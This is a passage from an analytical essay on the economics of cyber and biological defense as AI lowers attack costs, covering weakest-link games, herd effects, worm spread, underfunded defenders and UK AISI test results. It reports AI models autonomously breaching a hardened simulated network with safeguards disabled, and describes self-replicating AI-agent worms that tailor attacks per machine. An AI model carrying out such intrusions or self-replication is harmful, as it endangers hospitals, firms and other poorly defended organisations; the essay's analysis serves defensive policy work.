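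So far the attacker's effort has been fixed. Varian also considers an attacker who chooses how hard to try, in a contest where only the difference between the two sides' efforts matters. He divides each side's cost per unit of effort by what that side would gain by winning. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to work at full capacity and the attacks continue.

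A fall in the attacker's costs can therefore suddenly make a weakest-link system vulnerable. In the example, the defender with the highest cost has a ratio of 0.5, so an attacker with a ratio of 0.6 would give up even against a weakest-link system. If AI tools halved the attacker's costs, the attacker's ratio would fall to 0.3, and that defender could no longer deter the attack. Under the sum rule, the attacker would still give up, because it would face the defender with the lowest cost, whose ratio is 0.1.

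Attackers usually combine their efforts by the maximum rule, since one successful break-in is enough. In *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) analyze a group of these "best-shot" attackers facing "weakest-link" defenders, who are only as secure as their weakest member. They find that only one attacker may be active while the rest free ride, and that the active attacker need not be the one who most wants to win.

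Some attackers don't want to reach everyone, a case Grossklags and his co-authors call the "weakest target". For example, a criminal who wants any computer from which to send junk mail takes the least protected ones. A careless defender then does not undo the others' work, and may spare them by attracting the attack. But this helps the others only while attackers have to choose among targets. If automation makes it practical to try attacks on everyone, being slightly safer than a neighbor helps much less.

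### When a precaution pays only if the neighbor takes it too

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Someone had checked in the bag containing it with another airline in Malta. The bag changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. Pan Am could have inspected all of its own passengers' bags and still missed the bomb.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses airline baggage to introduce a model in which each party can remove the risk that starts with itself but not the risk that comes from others. In the model, p is the chance of a loss that starts with the party itself, q is the chance of one from an unprotected neighbor, L is the size of the loss and c is the cost of the precaution. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second loss adds nothing to the first, just as a plane can be destroyed only once.

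Suppose two companies have linked networks. Each has a 10 percent chance of a direct infection in a year and a 20 percent chance of catching one from an unprotected neighbor. The second figure can be higher because some infections pass through a company without harming it. An infection costs 1,000 and the precaution costs 90. The table gives one company's expected cost for the year.

| | The neighbor takes the precaution | The neighbor does not |
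|---|---|---|
| The company takes it | 90 | 290 |
| The company does not | 100 | 280 |

If the neighbor takes the precaution, a company that also takes it spends 90 to save 100. If the neighbor does not, the precaution still prevents the direct infection, but in 20 percent of those cases the company would have suffered the loss anyway, so the saving falls to pL(1 − q), or 80, which is less than the precaution costs. The companies can settle on both being careful, at a cost of 90 each, or on both being careless, at 280 each, and in either case neither gains by switching alone.

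More unprotected neighbors can make the problem much worse. On a computer network, each one can infect a company, so with k of them the company's precaution is worth pL(1 − q)^k. That value is only about 11 with ten unprotected neighbors, and it approaches zero as the number grows. Airlines have less of a problem because a bomb explodes only once and might be transferred to any of the other airlines. If ten careless airlines each posed the same total risk of 20 percent, spread evenly over the others, checking one's own bags would still be worth about 82.

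Apartment fires are in between. Heal's insurance agent told him that a serious fire usually destroys its own floor, damages two floors above with smoke and flames, and damages two below with water from the hoses. A tenant therefore has to worry about the neighbors on those floors but not the whole tower. Network engineers can create a similar limit by dividing a network so that only two unprotected neighbors can reach each company instead of ten. The precaution is then worth 64 again instead of 11, and one weak defender is less likely to harm everybody.

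When companies differ, a few early adopters can bring in the rest. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) shows when this happens. Suppose three linked companies face costs of 60, 75 and 90 for the same precaution, which is worth 64 to a company with two unprotected neighbors, 80 with one and 100 with none. The company with a cost of 60 adopts it whatever the others do. The company with a cost of 75 then has only one unprotected neighbor, so it adopts too. The last company now has none, so it also adopts. If the first company's cost had been 70, all three could have remained unprotected, and a subsidy of slightly more than 6 to that company would then have protected them all.

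A fine of slightly more than 10 for skipping the precaution would also lead both companies in the original pair to take it. The precaution would then be worth taking whatever the neighbor did, and each company would save 190 compared with both being careless. An insurer that covered both could get the same result by requiring the precaution from each and lowering each premium by 100. Two separate insurers would find this harder, because each could offer a discount of only 80 while its client's neighbor went without the precaution.

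Kunreuther and Heal also consider making companies liable for infections they pass on because they skipped a precaution. This liability falls only on companies that failed to protect themselves, so it works much like a negligence rule and conflicts less with Varian's result than it seems to. The harder problem is proving where an infection came from. Investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag destroyed Flight 103 and where it had come from, and few hacked companies could pay for a comparable investigation.

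A trade association could do some of this without a government. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could agree to screen all bags and refuse transfers from any airline that did not. Such an agreement works only if members can do without those they exclude. A hospital network, for example, can refuse a careless software supplier more easily than it can refuse the only clinic in a rural county.

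### What happens in the laboratory?

The models assume that people are selfish and calculate well. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the models' predictions by having people contribute to a shared good under each of the three rules. The players moved in turn in one version and made sealed bids in the other, without knowing what the others had bid.

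When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory. It predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, because players who contribute less also receive less protection. It predicts the most under the best-shot rule, because a second contribution adds nothing. With sealed bids, players moved only partway toward the theoretical ideal. This fits Varian's point about visible commitments, and suggests that companies would protect a shared network better if they could check one another's security.

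The experiment is weaker evidence about how safe a weakest-link system would be. A group can have little free riding and still be poorly protected, as the example with ten defenders showed. The players were also supplying a shared good and faced no opponent searching for the least careful of them.

Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) found in the laboratory that a harsher remedy, excluding the lowest contributor, raised contributions. Exclusion can also improve a weakest-link group by changing its membership. If the three defenders with the highest costs left the group of ten, the other seven could reach 63 percent reliability instead of 50. But the three who left would not share that protection, so the gain does not show how to protect a whole society.

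### Which rule applies to which defense?

| Protection | Closest rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a widely used program for flaws | Summation | Each flaw found and fixed helps all users, whoever finds it |
| A network in which any machine can reach the others | Weakest link | One infected machine gives an attacker a way to the rest |
| Containing an outbreak across borders | Weaker-link | A country that lets the disease spread can keep reinfecting others |
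| Designing a vaccine | Better-shot | The best design does the most good, and a second one adds something |
| Writing a patch for common code | Best shot | One good fix is enough for everyone who uses the code |

Arce and Sandler count pest eradication and virus protection on shared networks among weaker-link goods. They classify vaccine development as better-shot because the world gained from having two polio vaccines, Jonas Salk's and Albert Sabin's, though one did more good than the other.

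For outbreaks, the weaker-link rule fits governments better than individuals. A whole country without controls can keep an epidemic going, but one unvaccinated person does not undo the protection as one infected computer can, because a disease can die out once enough people are immune. Incentives also differ. A company on a linked network has more reason to protect itself when its neighbors do, but Kunreuther and Heal point out that a person has less reason to get vaccinated when everybody else has.

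The rule can also change between inventing a protection and using it. Inventing a vaccine may take only one excellent laboratory, but protecting people with it takes millions of separate decisions. Similarly, Microsoft had to write the patch for the flaw WannaCry used only once, but each owner then had to install it, and a single unpatched computer could let the program into a company's network. The Firefox experiment showed that publishing a patch can even help attackers target owners who have not yet installed it.

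Buterin's d/acc program faces a difficulty if protection is a weakest-link good once a defense has been invented. A few rich and talented groups can speed up invention, and AI that finds and repairs flaws should help them, but new defenses do little for owners who don't install them. An invention that removes the need for a decision, such as an update that installs itself, deals with this better than a stronger defense that every owner has to set up.

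The change can also go in the defenders' favor. Grossklags and colleagues describe two computers that exchange messages. At first, the less secure computer determines how safe the messages are. Once both are secure enough, an attacker trying to stop the messages may attack the routes between them instead. The attacker must then block every route, so one surviving route is enough to keep the computers connected, and the weakest-link problem has become a best-shot one.

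### Restricting access is a weakest-link good too

Central control has the same problem, even though it restricts the capability instead of hardening the targets. One developer that publishes an equally dangerous model undoes the others' precautions, as DeepSeek's model did with Moonshot's cuts to Kimi.

Arce and Sandler list nuclear nonproliferation as a better-shot good. A powerful country can do much of the work for everyone by pressing other governments and paying to secure dangerous material. But they class the enforcement of international treaties, such as those against smuggling, as a weaker-link good, since smugglers can use the country with the laxest controls. Both descriptions fit AI to some extent. The United States can slow many foreign developers at once by restricting their access to chips, but keeping model weights unreleased depends much more on the least cautious developer.

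A developer that holds back a new capability until a competitor publishes it still gives defenders time to adapt, so the competitor's release does not completely undo the benefit of holding back.

Varian's liability result may also apply here. If developers had to meet a fixed standard before publishing weights and pay for the harm when they fell short, each would know what to expect of its competitors and would lose less business by being cautious. The standard would have to bind developers in every country able to build such a model, which no single country's courts can do. There are far fewer such developers than owners of vulnerable computers, so fewer parties would have to meet the standard. But attackers everywhere can use a published model, so one developer's failure can do harm more widely than one unpatched computer, which usually endangers only the machines it can reach.

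## Does partial adoption protect those who do not adopt?

People who adopt a defense can protect those who do not, even though a careless person can undo others' precautions under the weakest-link rule. This protection is called a herd effect. For example, if most people in a town are immune to a disease, someone who brings it in will probably infect few others, so residents who never got vaccinated may stay healthy too. Decentralized defense depends heavily on herd effects because some people will always refuse a voluntary measure, forget about it or lack the money for it.

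### How many adopters are enough?

An outbreak dies out once the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects, falls below 1. Suppose that a share a of the population adopts a defense, and that the defense prevents a fraction e of the infections adopters would otherwise catch. R then falls to R(1 − ae). Setting this equal to 1 gives the coverage threshold, the share of people who must adopt the defense to stop the outbreak:

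a = (1 − 1/R) / e

If R is 3 and the defense is 80 percent effective, 83 percent of people must adopt it to stop an outbreak. If R is 1.5, 42 percent is enough. For a disease like measles, with an R of about 15, the formula gives 117 percent, so the outbreak would continue even if everyone adopted the defense.

Some defenses also keep adopters from infecting others. Suppose a measure cuts both the chance of catching an infection and the chance of passing it on by 80 percent. An adopter is then a fifth as likely to catch the disease and, once infected, passes it to a fifth as many people, so adopters contribute only 4 percent as much to its spread as other people do. If 60 percent of people adopt the measure, R is multiplied by

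0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.424

An R of 3 falls to about 1.3, which is still too high to stop the outbreak. Coverage would have to reach 69 percent.

Non-adopters benefit even when adoption is below the threshold. In the standard model, where people become immune after recovering, an epidemic with an R of 3 eventually infects 94 percent of the population if nobody takes precautions. If 60 percent adopt this measure, the epidemic infects about 10 percent of the adopters and 41 percent of everyone else, so the non-adopters' risk falls by more than half.

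### Buterin's pandemic of 2042

Buterin opens his January 2025 essay with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air heavily, and people carry pocket testers that detect the new virus in a single breath. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Two months later the outbreak is over, although simulations suggest that twenty years earlier the disease could have been five times worse than Covid.

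Filtration and partial adoption can together bring R below 1. If R starts at 3, roughly the early estimates for Covid, and filtration halves it to 1.5, the 60 percent who follow the protocol bring it down to about 0.64, assuming the protocol is as effective as the 80 percent measure above. Under the same assumption, filtration would only need to cut R by about 21 percent to bring it down to 1.

The result depends on what "five times worse" means. If the virus is five times as deadly, the calculation doesn't change. If it is five times as contagious, R starts at 15, and filtration would have to cut transmission by 84 percent. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that mass deployment of better ventilation, filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light would cut the transmission of a measles-like disease by 68 percent. That would lower an R of 15 to 4.8, and the 60 percent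 who comply would lower it to about 2, so the outbreak would keep growing.

Sixty percent is a reasonable guess for compliance. *Ending respiratory infections* treats it as a realistic ceiling for a preventive shot or pill, based on how many people accept existing vaccines. It is uncertain whether people would respond as readily to a beeping device, since they would have to do so every time it beeped.

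These calculations also assume random mixing, meaning that adopters and non-adopters are equally likely to meet anyone. In reality, families, workplaces and congregations tend to share habits, so non-adopters meet each other more often. Once filtration has lowered R to 1.5, an infected non-adopter infects 1.5 people on average, before counting adopters' protection. With 60 percent national compliance and random mixing, 40 percent of that person's contacts are other non-adopters, so they infect 0.6 non-adopters on average. If 70 percent of their contacts are non-adopters, they infect 1.05, and the disease can keep spreading among non-adopters. Some communities can therefore have almost no herd protection even when national compliance is 60 percent.

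### What trials of clean air and masks have found

Germicidal light reliably kills microbes in the laboratory, but its measured effect on infections in people has been small. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* describes a randomized trial of ultraviolet lamps in the common areas of homes for older adults. Infections did not differ significantly within individual study cycles, but were 12.2 percent lower in a model covering all the cycles. If filtration in 2042 cut R by only that much, from 3 to 2.6, the 60 percent who complied would bring it down to about 1.1, and infections would keep growing because R would still be above 1.

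Other results are also uncertain. The review *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities* describes a study in which Jutkowitz and colleagues compared Covid cases before and after 81 nursing homes added ultraviolet units to their air conditioning. Weekly cases fell by 1.69 per 1,000 residents, but the margin of error included a small increase. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* tested a shorter ultraviolet wavelength without assigning homes at random. Homes with lamps in common rooms had fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. But the association was weaker in homes that also had lamps in residents' own rooms, although the extra lamps should have given more protection. Other differences between the homes may therefore explain the result.

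These trials probably understate what clean air could do if it were everywhere. Residents can still catch an infection in an untreated bedroom, and staff can bring one in from a bus or a shop. A trial in a few buildings also misses most of the herd effect, because the surrounding town is just as infectious as before. The trials do show that we can't assume filtration halves R just because a device removes most viruses from a test chamber. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial that should give better evidence. It uses 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. Some of the devices have hidden filters that block the light, so residents and staff cannot tell which ones work.

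For masks, 80 percent looks optimistic. In Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in about 300 villages during the Covid pandemic and compared them with about 300 others. Mask wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and infections with symptoms fell by about 9 percent. Dividing that drop by the 29 percent of people who started wearing masks gives an effect of roughly a third per wearer. If following Buterin's protocol cut both catching and passing on the disease by a third, 60 percent compliance would lower an R of 1.5 only to about 1.0. His protocol should do better, because people who test positive stay home and better masks are available than the ones the villagers wore. But it would have less room for error than he suggests.

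### Does patching a computer protect the neighbors?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, so it too has a reproduction number, which is the average number of machines each infected one infects before somebody cleans it. A patched computer protects its neighbors by not passing the worm on. In principle, enough patching can stop a worm before it reaches unpatched computers.

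A worm's R can be very high, because a computer can contact far more machines in a day than a person can meet people. *AgentWorm* (2026) models a worm that spreads among AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks and exchange messages. If, in each cycle, every agent is in contact with five others and operators clean 5 percent of the infected agents, R is between 21 and 32. To stop the worm, a perfect defense would have to cover 95 to 97 percent of agents, and a defense that was 90 percent effective would fail even if everyone adopted it. The model assumes that all agents have the same number of contacts, and real operators might respond faster. But even if they cleaned half of the infected agents in each cycle, 37 to 58 percent would remain infected in the model.

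AI can also lower e, the effectiveness of each patch. WannaCry relied on a fixed set of methods, so the right patch made a computer immune to it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine. In 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 percent. It also used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended. The researchers deliberately gave every machine a common weakness, so the 62 percent figure does not predict how far the worm would spread in a real company. But the experiment shows that an owner who fixes one flaw may still be vulnerable through others. If a patch prevents only half of infections, no level of coverage can stop a worm with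 an R of 3.

Against such a worm, broader defenses should protect non-adopters more than individual patches do. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into isolated parts, which slows the worm whatever method it uses.

Unprotected machines are also often on the same network. According to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, Anthropic warned in October 2026 that small AI models might be only months away from copying themselves across smart ovens, televisions and vacuum cleaners. Many owners never update these devices, and a home often has several. A well-patched laptop in the same house would do little to stop a worm from spreading between them.

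So far, luck has sometimes stopped attacks that patching did not. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, which halted the attack after seven hours, according to Halstead and Righetti (2026) in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage, and that a worst-case version of WannaCry or NotPetya could have caused around $100 billion.

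### Why a few well-connected computers matter so much

Computers differ far more than people in how many others they are connected to. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, showed that this can eliminate the epidemic threshold altogether. In their model, an infected computer infects its neighbors at one rate, and owners clean infected computers at another. A cleaned computer can catch the virus again. The first rate divided by the second is the spreading rate, λ. If every computer has k links, the virus dies out when λ is below 1/k. On an uneven network, the threshold is

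λ = (average of k) / (average of k²)

The square appears because a computer with 100 times as many links is about 100 times as likely to catch the virus and can pass it to 100 times as many others. Suppose 99 percent of computers have 2 links and 1 percent, the hubs, have 200. The average is about 4. If every computer had 4 links, the threshold would be 0.25, but with the hubs it is about 0.01. A virus with a λ of 0.1 would therefore persist on the network with hubs, though it would die out if the links were spread evenly.

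In a scale-free network, where a few hubs have far more links than average, the average of k² increases without limit as the network grows. The threshold therefore approaches zero, so even a virus that spreads very slowly can survive. Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proved in *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* that this holds whether hubs connect mainly to one another or to computers with few links.

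The theory explained a puzzle in records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Many strains survived for 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. Yet a surviving virus usually infected no more than about one computer in 1,000. On an even network, every such virus would have needed a λ only just above the threshold, an unlikely coincidence. A scale-free network has no threshold, so a slowly spreading virus can persist while infecting very few computers.

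It does mean that protecting computers at random works badly. In the example with 1 percent hubs, owners would have to protect 90 percent of computers at random to eliminate a virus with a λ of 0.1. Protecting only the hubs would also eliminate it, because the remaining computers have at most two links each, which raises the threshold to at least 0.5. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, also by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, reports the same pattern in simulations. At a λ of 0.25, protecting the best-connected 16 percent of computers stopped the virus, while random protection had to reach nearly all of them. *Immunization of Real Complex Communication Networks* reports a minimum of as much as 80 percent for random protection.

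Real networks are finite, so they have a threshold. But the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes it as very small in large networks, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that it can be about a tenth of the threshold on a network with the same average number of links spread evenly. A more serious limitation is that the theory fits viruses that travel along existing connections, such as email contacts. WannaCry tried internet addresses at random, so a machine did not need many regular contacts to spread it widely. Against worms like that, protecting hubs helps less and the overall share of machines protected matters more.

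The result is still encouraging for hardening, because a few owners can protect many others if they run the hubs. But voluntary adoption doesn't ensure that those owners will act. The paper compares ordinary antivirus use to random protection, since it depends on the goodwill of individual users and system managers.

### When the attacker chooses the target

Unlike diseases, burglars and ransomware gangs choose their victims, so one person's defense can raise or lower the danger to others. Suppose a gang attacks 100 of 1,000 companies each year. If 600 of them install visible defenses that make the gang look elsewhere, it may still attack 100 companies, all among the remaining 400. The risk to each unprotected company then rises from 10 to 25 percent.

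Hidden protection, by contrast, can benefit people who don't adopt it. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studies Lojack, a radio transmitter concealed in a car so that the police can find it after a theft. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so they are as likely to take a protected car as any other, and any fall in thefts benefits all owners. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that after Lojack arrived, car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other factors might have contributed, but a general fall in crime is not a good explanation because other kinds of crime hardly changed. In high-crime areas, an additional Lojack was worth fifteen times what it cost society, but buyers received less than a tenth of the benefit, so too few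 people had a reason to buy one.

A simple calculation shows when hidden protection deters everyone. If an attack costs c, a successful attack brings in V, and a share a of targets has a defense that defeats it, an attacker expects to lose money when

a > 1 − c/V

This is the coverage threshold for a perfect defense, with V/c in place of R. If an attack costs $10,000 (c) and a success brings in $20,000 (V), hidden protection of just over half the targets makes attacks unprofitable, so the unprotected targets are safe too. If AI cuts the cost of an attack to $2,000, coverage has to exceed 90 percent. Guan and colleagues expect cheap, tailored attacks to threaten more kinds of targets, including some that were not worth an expert's time before.

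Good backups could deter ransomware gangs in the way Lojack deters thieves. A gang usually can't see from outside whether a company can restore its files, and a company that can is less likely to pay. But nobody seems to have produced figures for ransomware comparable to those for cars. A fall in attacks on companies without backups, in industries where most of their competitors have them, would be better evidence than a fall in total attacks. The total could stay the same if gangs moved from well-defended banks to poorly defended schools. Backups also don't stop gangs from stealing files and threatening to publish them.

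### Harms that do not spread

A toxin released into the air doesn't spread from person to person, and anthrax rarely does, so keeping one person from falling ill does little to protect others. If 60 percent of buildings have filters that remove 80 percent of a toxin, and the same number of people would have fallen ill in each building without filters, total harm falls by 48 percent. The filters protect everyone inside those buildings, including visitors who paid nothing, but people in the other 40 percent of buildings get no benefit. An attacker who knows which buildings have filters may even choose one without them.

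Some attacks start with a chosen target and then spread uncontrollably. According to Halstead and Righetti, NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it spread worldwide and caused about $10 billion in damage. Better defenses at its first targets might only have led the attackers to pick others. But once NotPetya was spreading, any company that contained it also protected the companies connected to its network, including those that had never installed the patch.

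## Who cannot afford to defend themselves?

An organization may not adopt a defense because it refuses to or because it lacks the means. A small hospital, for example, may know that its computers need updates but have nobody to install them. If many organizations are in that position, better defenses will mainly help those who could already protect themselves.

Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" in 2011, when she was a research director at the analyst firm 451 Research. It means the level of money, skill and influence below which an organization cannot defend itself adequately. Nather had previously run computer security for part of a Swiss investment bank and for the Texas Education Agency. Cisco's *The Security Bottom Line* (2019), to which she contributed after joining the company, divides what an organization needs into budget, expertise, capability and influence.

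### Why free tools are not enough

Cisco warns against setting a security budget as a percentage of the IT budget. At 10 percent, a bank with a $1 billion IT budget has $100 million for security tools, staff and outside services, while a startup with a $50,000 IT budget has $5,000. Yet both need backups and someone who can respond to an alarm at night.

Expertise means knowing which tools to choose and how to run them. Nather asked security professionals which technologies a company needed, and their answers ranged from four products to more than 31. If specialists disagree that much, a clinic manager is unlikely to work out the answer from advertisements.

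Capability is the ability to act on good advice. An organization that doesn't run its own network can't secure it, however good its advisers are. Dividing a network into isolated parts slows worms, but Cisco notes that this may be too difficult on an old network that several companies run. Owners of control systems can also wait years for an update if the manufacturer has to satisfy dozens of countries' rules.

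Organizations that spend less on security tend to have less influence over whether suppliers fix their products. In Cisco's survey, 38 percent of organizations that spent at least $1 million a year on security could always add security terms to a supplier's contract, compared with 17 percent of those that spent less than $250,000. Large organizations also tend to hear about flaws sooner. Among those with more than 10,000 employees, 86 percent learned of flaws from suppliers before the public did, compared with 60 percent of those with fewer than 1,000.

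Having more of one part does little to make up for lacking another. Joe Levy of the security company Sophos writes in *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line* that money without expertise buys "a shelf of unused tools", and that experts can't install what they recommend if the organization lacks capability. Within a single organization, the four parts therefore behave much like a weakest-link good.

Free tools alone do not enable an organization to defend itself. Suppose a clinic downloads a free scanner that finds 400 flaws in its computers. Someone still has to decide which flaws matter, ask the maker of the X-ray machine whether an update will break it, and restart the machine when no patient needs it. Cisco lists four abilities an organization should acquire, in this order: knowing what equipment it has, controlling changes to it, understanding which assets criminals want, and operating security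 products. A free product supplies only part of the last one. The fix that would have stopped WannaCry was also free, but many owners still had not installed it when the attack began 59 days after its release.

Cisco's survey suggests that even fairly large organizations have trouble paying for security. Of its 79 respondents, 84 percent said they could afford some but not all of the minimum security they needed. Only 7 percent of organizations with 1,000 to 9,999 employees could afford all of it, compared with 19 percent of smaller ones and 18 percent of larger ones. But with so few respondents, that 7 percent may be only two or three organizations. The survey probably understates the problem among the poorest organizations, because it left out any organization with fewer than 250 employees and questioned only security professionals, whom the poorest organizations don't have.

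Levy estimates that fewer than 35,000 of the world's 359 million businesses, or about 1 in 10,000, employ a chief information security officer. Most very small businesses don't need one, so the figure overstates the shortage. Still, security advice written for these executives probably reaches very few organizations directly.

### Hospitals with nothing to spare

Some defenders, such as American rural hospitals, have little money. More than 40 percent of these hospitals lose money on patient services, according to *Rural Hospitals at Risk of Closing*, published in October 2026 by the health policy center CHQPR. Taxes and grants cover some of these losses, but more than a quarter of rural hospitals still lost money overall in 2025. The center considers nearly 700, a third of the total, at risk of closing.

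Hospitals in general are not much better off. *America's rural hospitals need a new financial strategy* (Meyer, 2026) cites data from more than 1,300 American hospitals whose median operating margin for the year had fallen to 1.1 percent by September. A hospital with that margin and $30 million in revenue has $330,000 left over. Watching its network around the clock would take about five people, since a week has 168 hours and staff take vacations. If each cost $150,000 a year, the team would cost $750,000, more than twice what the hospital has left.

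These figures measure finances, not security, and a hospital that loses money may still get good protection from a larger chain that owns it. But they show why telling hospitals to spend more may have no effect. An attack can also leave a hospital with less money for defense. Dyrda (2026), in *Hospital cyberattacks are now a credit risk*, reports that the rating agency Fitch links cyberattacks to financial stress and credit ratings at vulnerable hospitals. A lower rating usually makes it more expensive to borrow, including to replace old equipment.

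In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also call schools, power grids and small government agencies poorly defended. Each probably lacks something different. A state agency may have thousands of employees but, as Cisco notes, a small budget that changes from year to year. A water company may have money but depend on pumps and control systems built to last for decades, whose makers no longer update the software. A small firm may have modern equipment but be too small a customer to get better security from its suppliers.

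Poorer countries may face all of these problems at once. Their hospitals and ministries often buy the same software as those in rich countries, with much smaller budgets, and their best security specialists can work remotely for foreign employers. In 2019, Cisco cited an estimate that the world already had nearly 3 million too few of these specialists.

### A hardened network falls for $168

Until recently, an organization with little money could hope that skilled hackers would not bother with it. Test results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, give it less reason for that hope. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder simulations.

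AISI's hardest simulation so far, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It simulates a research company whose network has three separately managed parts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each computer that looks for attacks. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it has no planted way in. The model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no passwords for it, and it had to gain control of the research division's Windows systems.

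AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs as 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A true success rate of about 80 percent could plausibly produce 12 successes in 12 runs, but even that rate is very high against a network designed to resist attack.

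| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes conditions that favored the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.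 The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onward.

Some of these conditions should reassure a large bank more than a small clinic. Unlike a bank, a clinic probably has nobody watching its network at night. It is also more likely to have missed three months of updates, and it may have old, forgotten computers, which Zero Energy did not include. But many small organizations keep their email and files with a large cloud company, whose specialists handle much of the security. Zero Energy ran entirely on the simulated company's own machines, so it is weaker evidence about attacks on those services.

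Criminals can't buy GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. They would have to bypass them or wait for an equally capable open-weight model. In tests during 2025, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months, and it later measured smaller gaps. It cautions that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability. If the 6-to-10-month lag still holds, an open-weight model as capable as Astra could appear between June and October 2027. That would leave enough time to install many updates, but probably not to replace a hospital's old equipment.

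### When a small target becomes worth attacking

As the cost of an attack falls, criminals can profit from victims who can pay only a little. Suppose that skilled hackers need several weeks, at a cost of $20,000, to break into a well-protected company, and that one victim in ten pays. The ransom has to be more than $200,000 for the attacks to be profitable, which rules out most small firms. If an AI model can do the same work for $168, the ransom only has to be more than $1,680, which almost any business can pay.

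This comparison exaggerates the change, because after breaking in, the gang still has to negotiate the ransom and launder the money. If that costs another $2,000 per attack, the smallest profitable ransom in this example falls from $220,000 to about $21,700, a factor of ten instead of more than a hundred. Victims who were too small to be worth attacking still lose much of their protection, and they would lose more if AI also handled the negotiations.

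AI also reduces attackers' need to choose among targets. A gang of ten skilled people may have time for only a few dozen careful attacks a year, but it could buy a thousand AI runs at $168 each for $168,000.

In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining cheap open-weight models with automated hacking programs that security testers had developed for legitimate use. These programs search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run on many targets.

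None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. This fits security writer Adrian Sanabria's argument in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that criminals want easy money and have little reason to look for new flaws while years-old ones still work. He expects them to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack. So organizations that leave old flaws unfixed can be harmed long before criminals have anything as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

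### Does AI make defense cheap too?

Defenders can use AI too, and some of the benefits reach organizations that do nothing themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding certain software flaws. The tools were freely available, and defenders used them to improve widely used software. A clinic that has never heard of these tools still benefits if its software updates automatically. They don't claim that such transitions are painless, and recall that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

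AI is now speeding up repairs too. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC said that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that AI can find so many flaws that the hard part is now checking, disclosing and fixing them.

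For an organization that installs updates by hand, more fixes mean more work. Suppose it uses 40 products, and a technician needs two hours a month to test and install the updates for each one. That takes 80 hours a month, or half of a full-time job. If the suppliers switch to weekly updates and each round still takes two hours per product, the work grows to about 350 hours a month, which is more than two full-time jobs. Faster fixes can also leave customers who update late in more danger than before, because attackers can learn from each fix, as in the Firefox experiment.

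Automatic updates remove most of this work and require no expertise from the customer. They are the best example of low-cost defense, but they don't help with equipment whose maker has stopped issuing fixes. Some owners also turn them off for good reasons. A hospital, for example, may not want a machine to restart during an operation, or may need the manufacturer's approval before changing a medical device.

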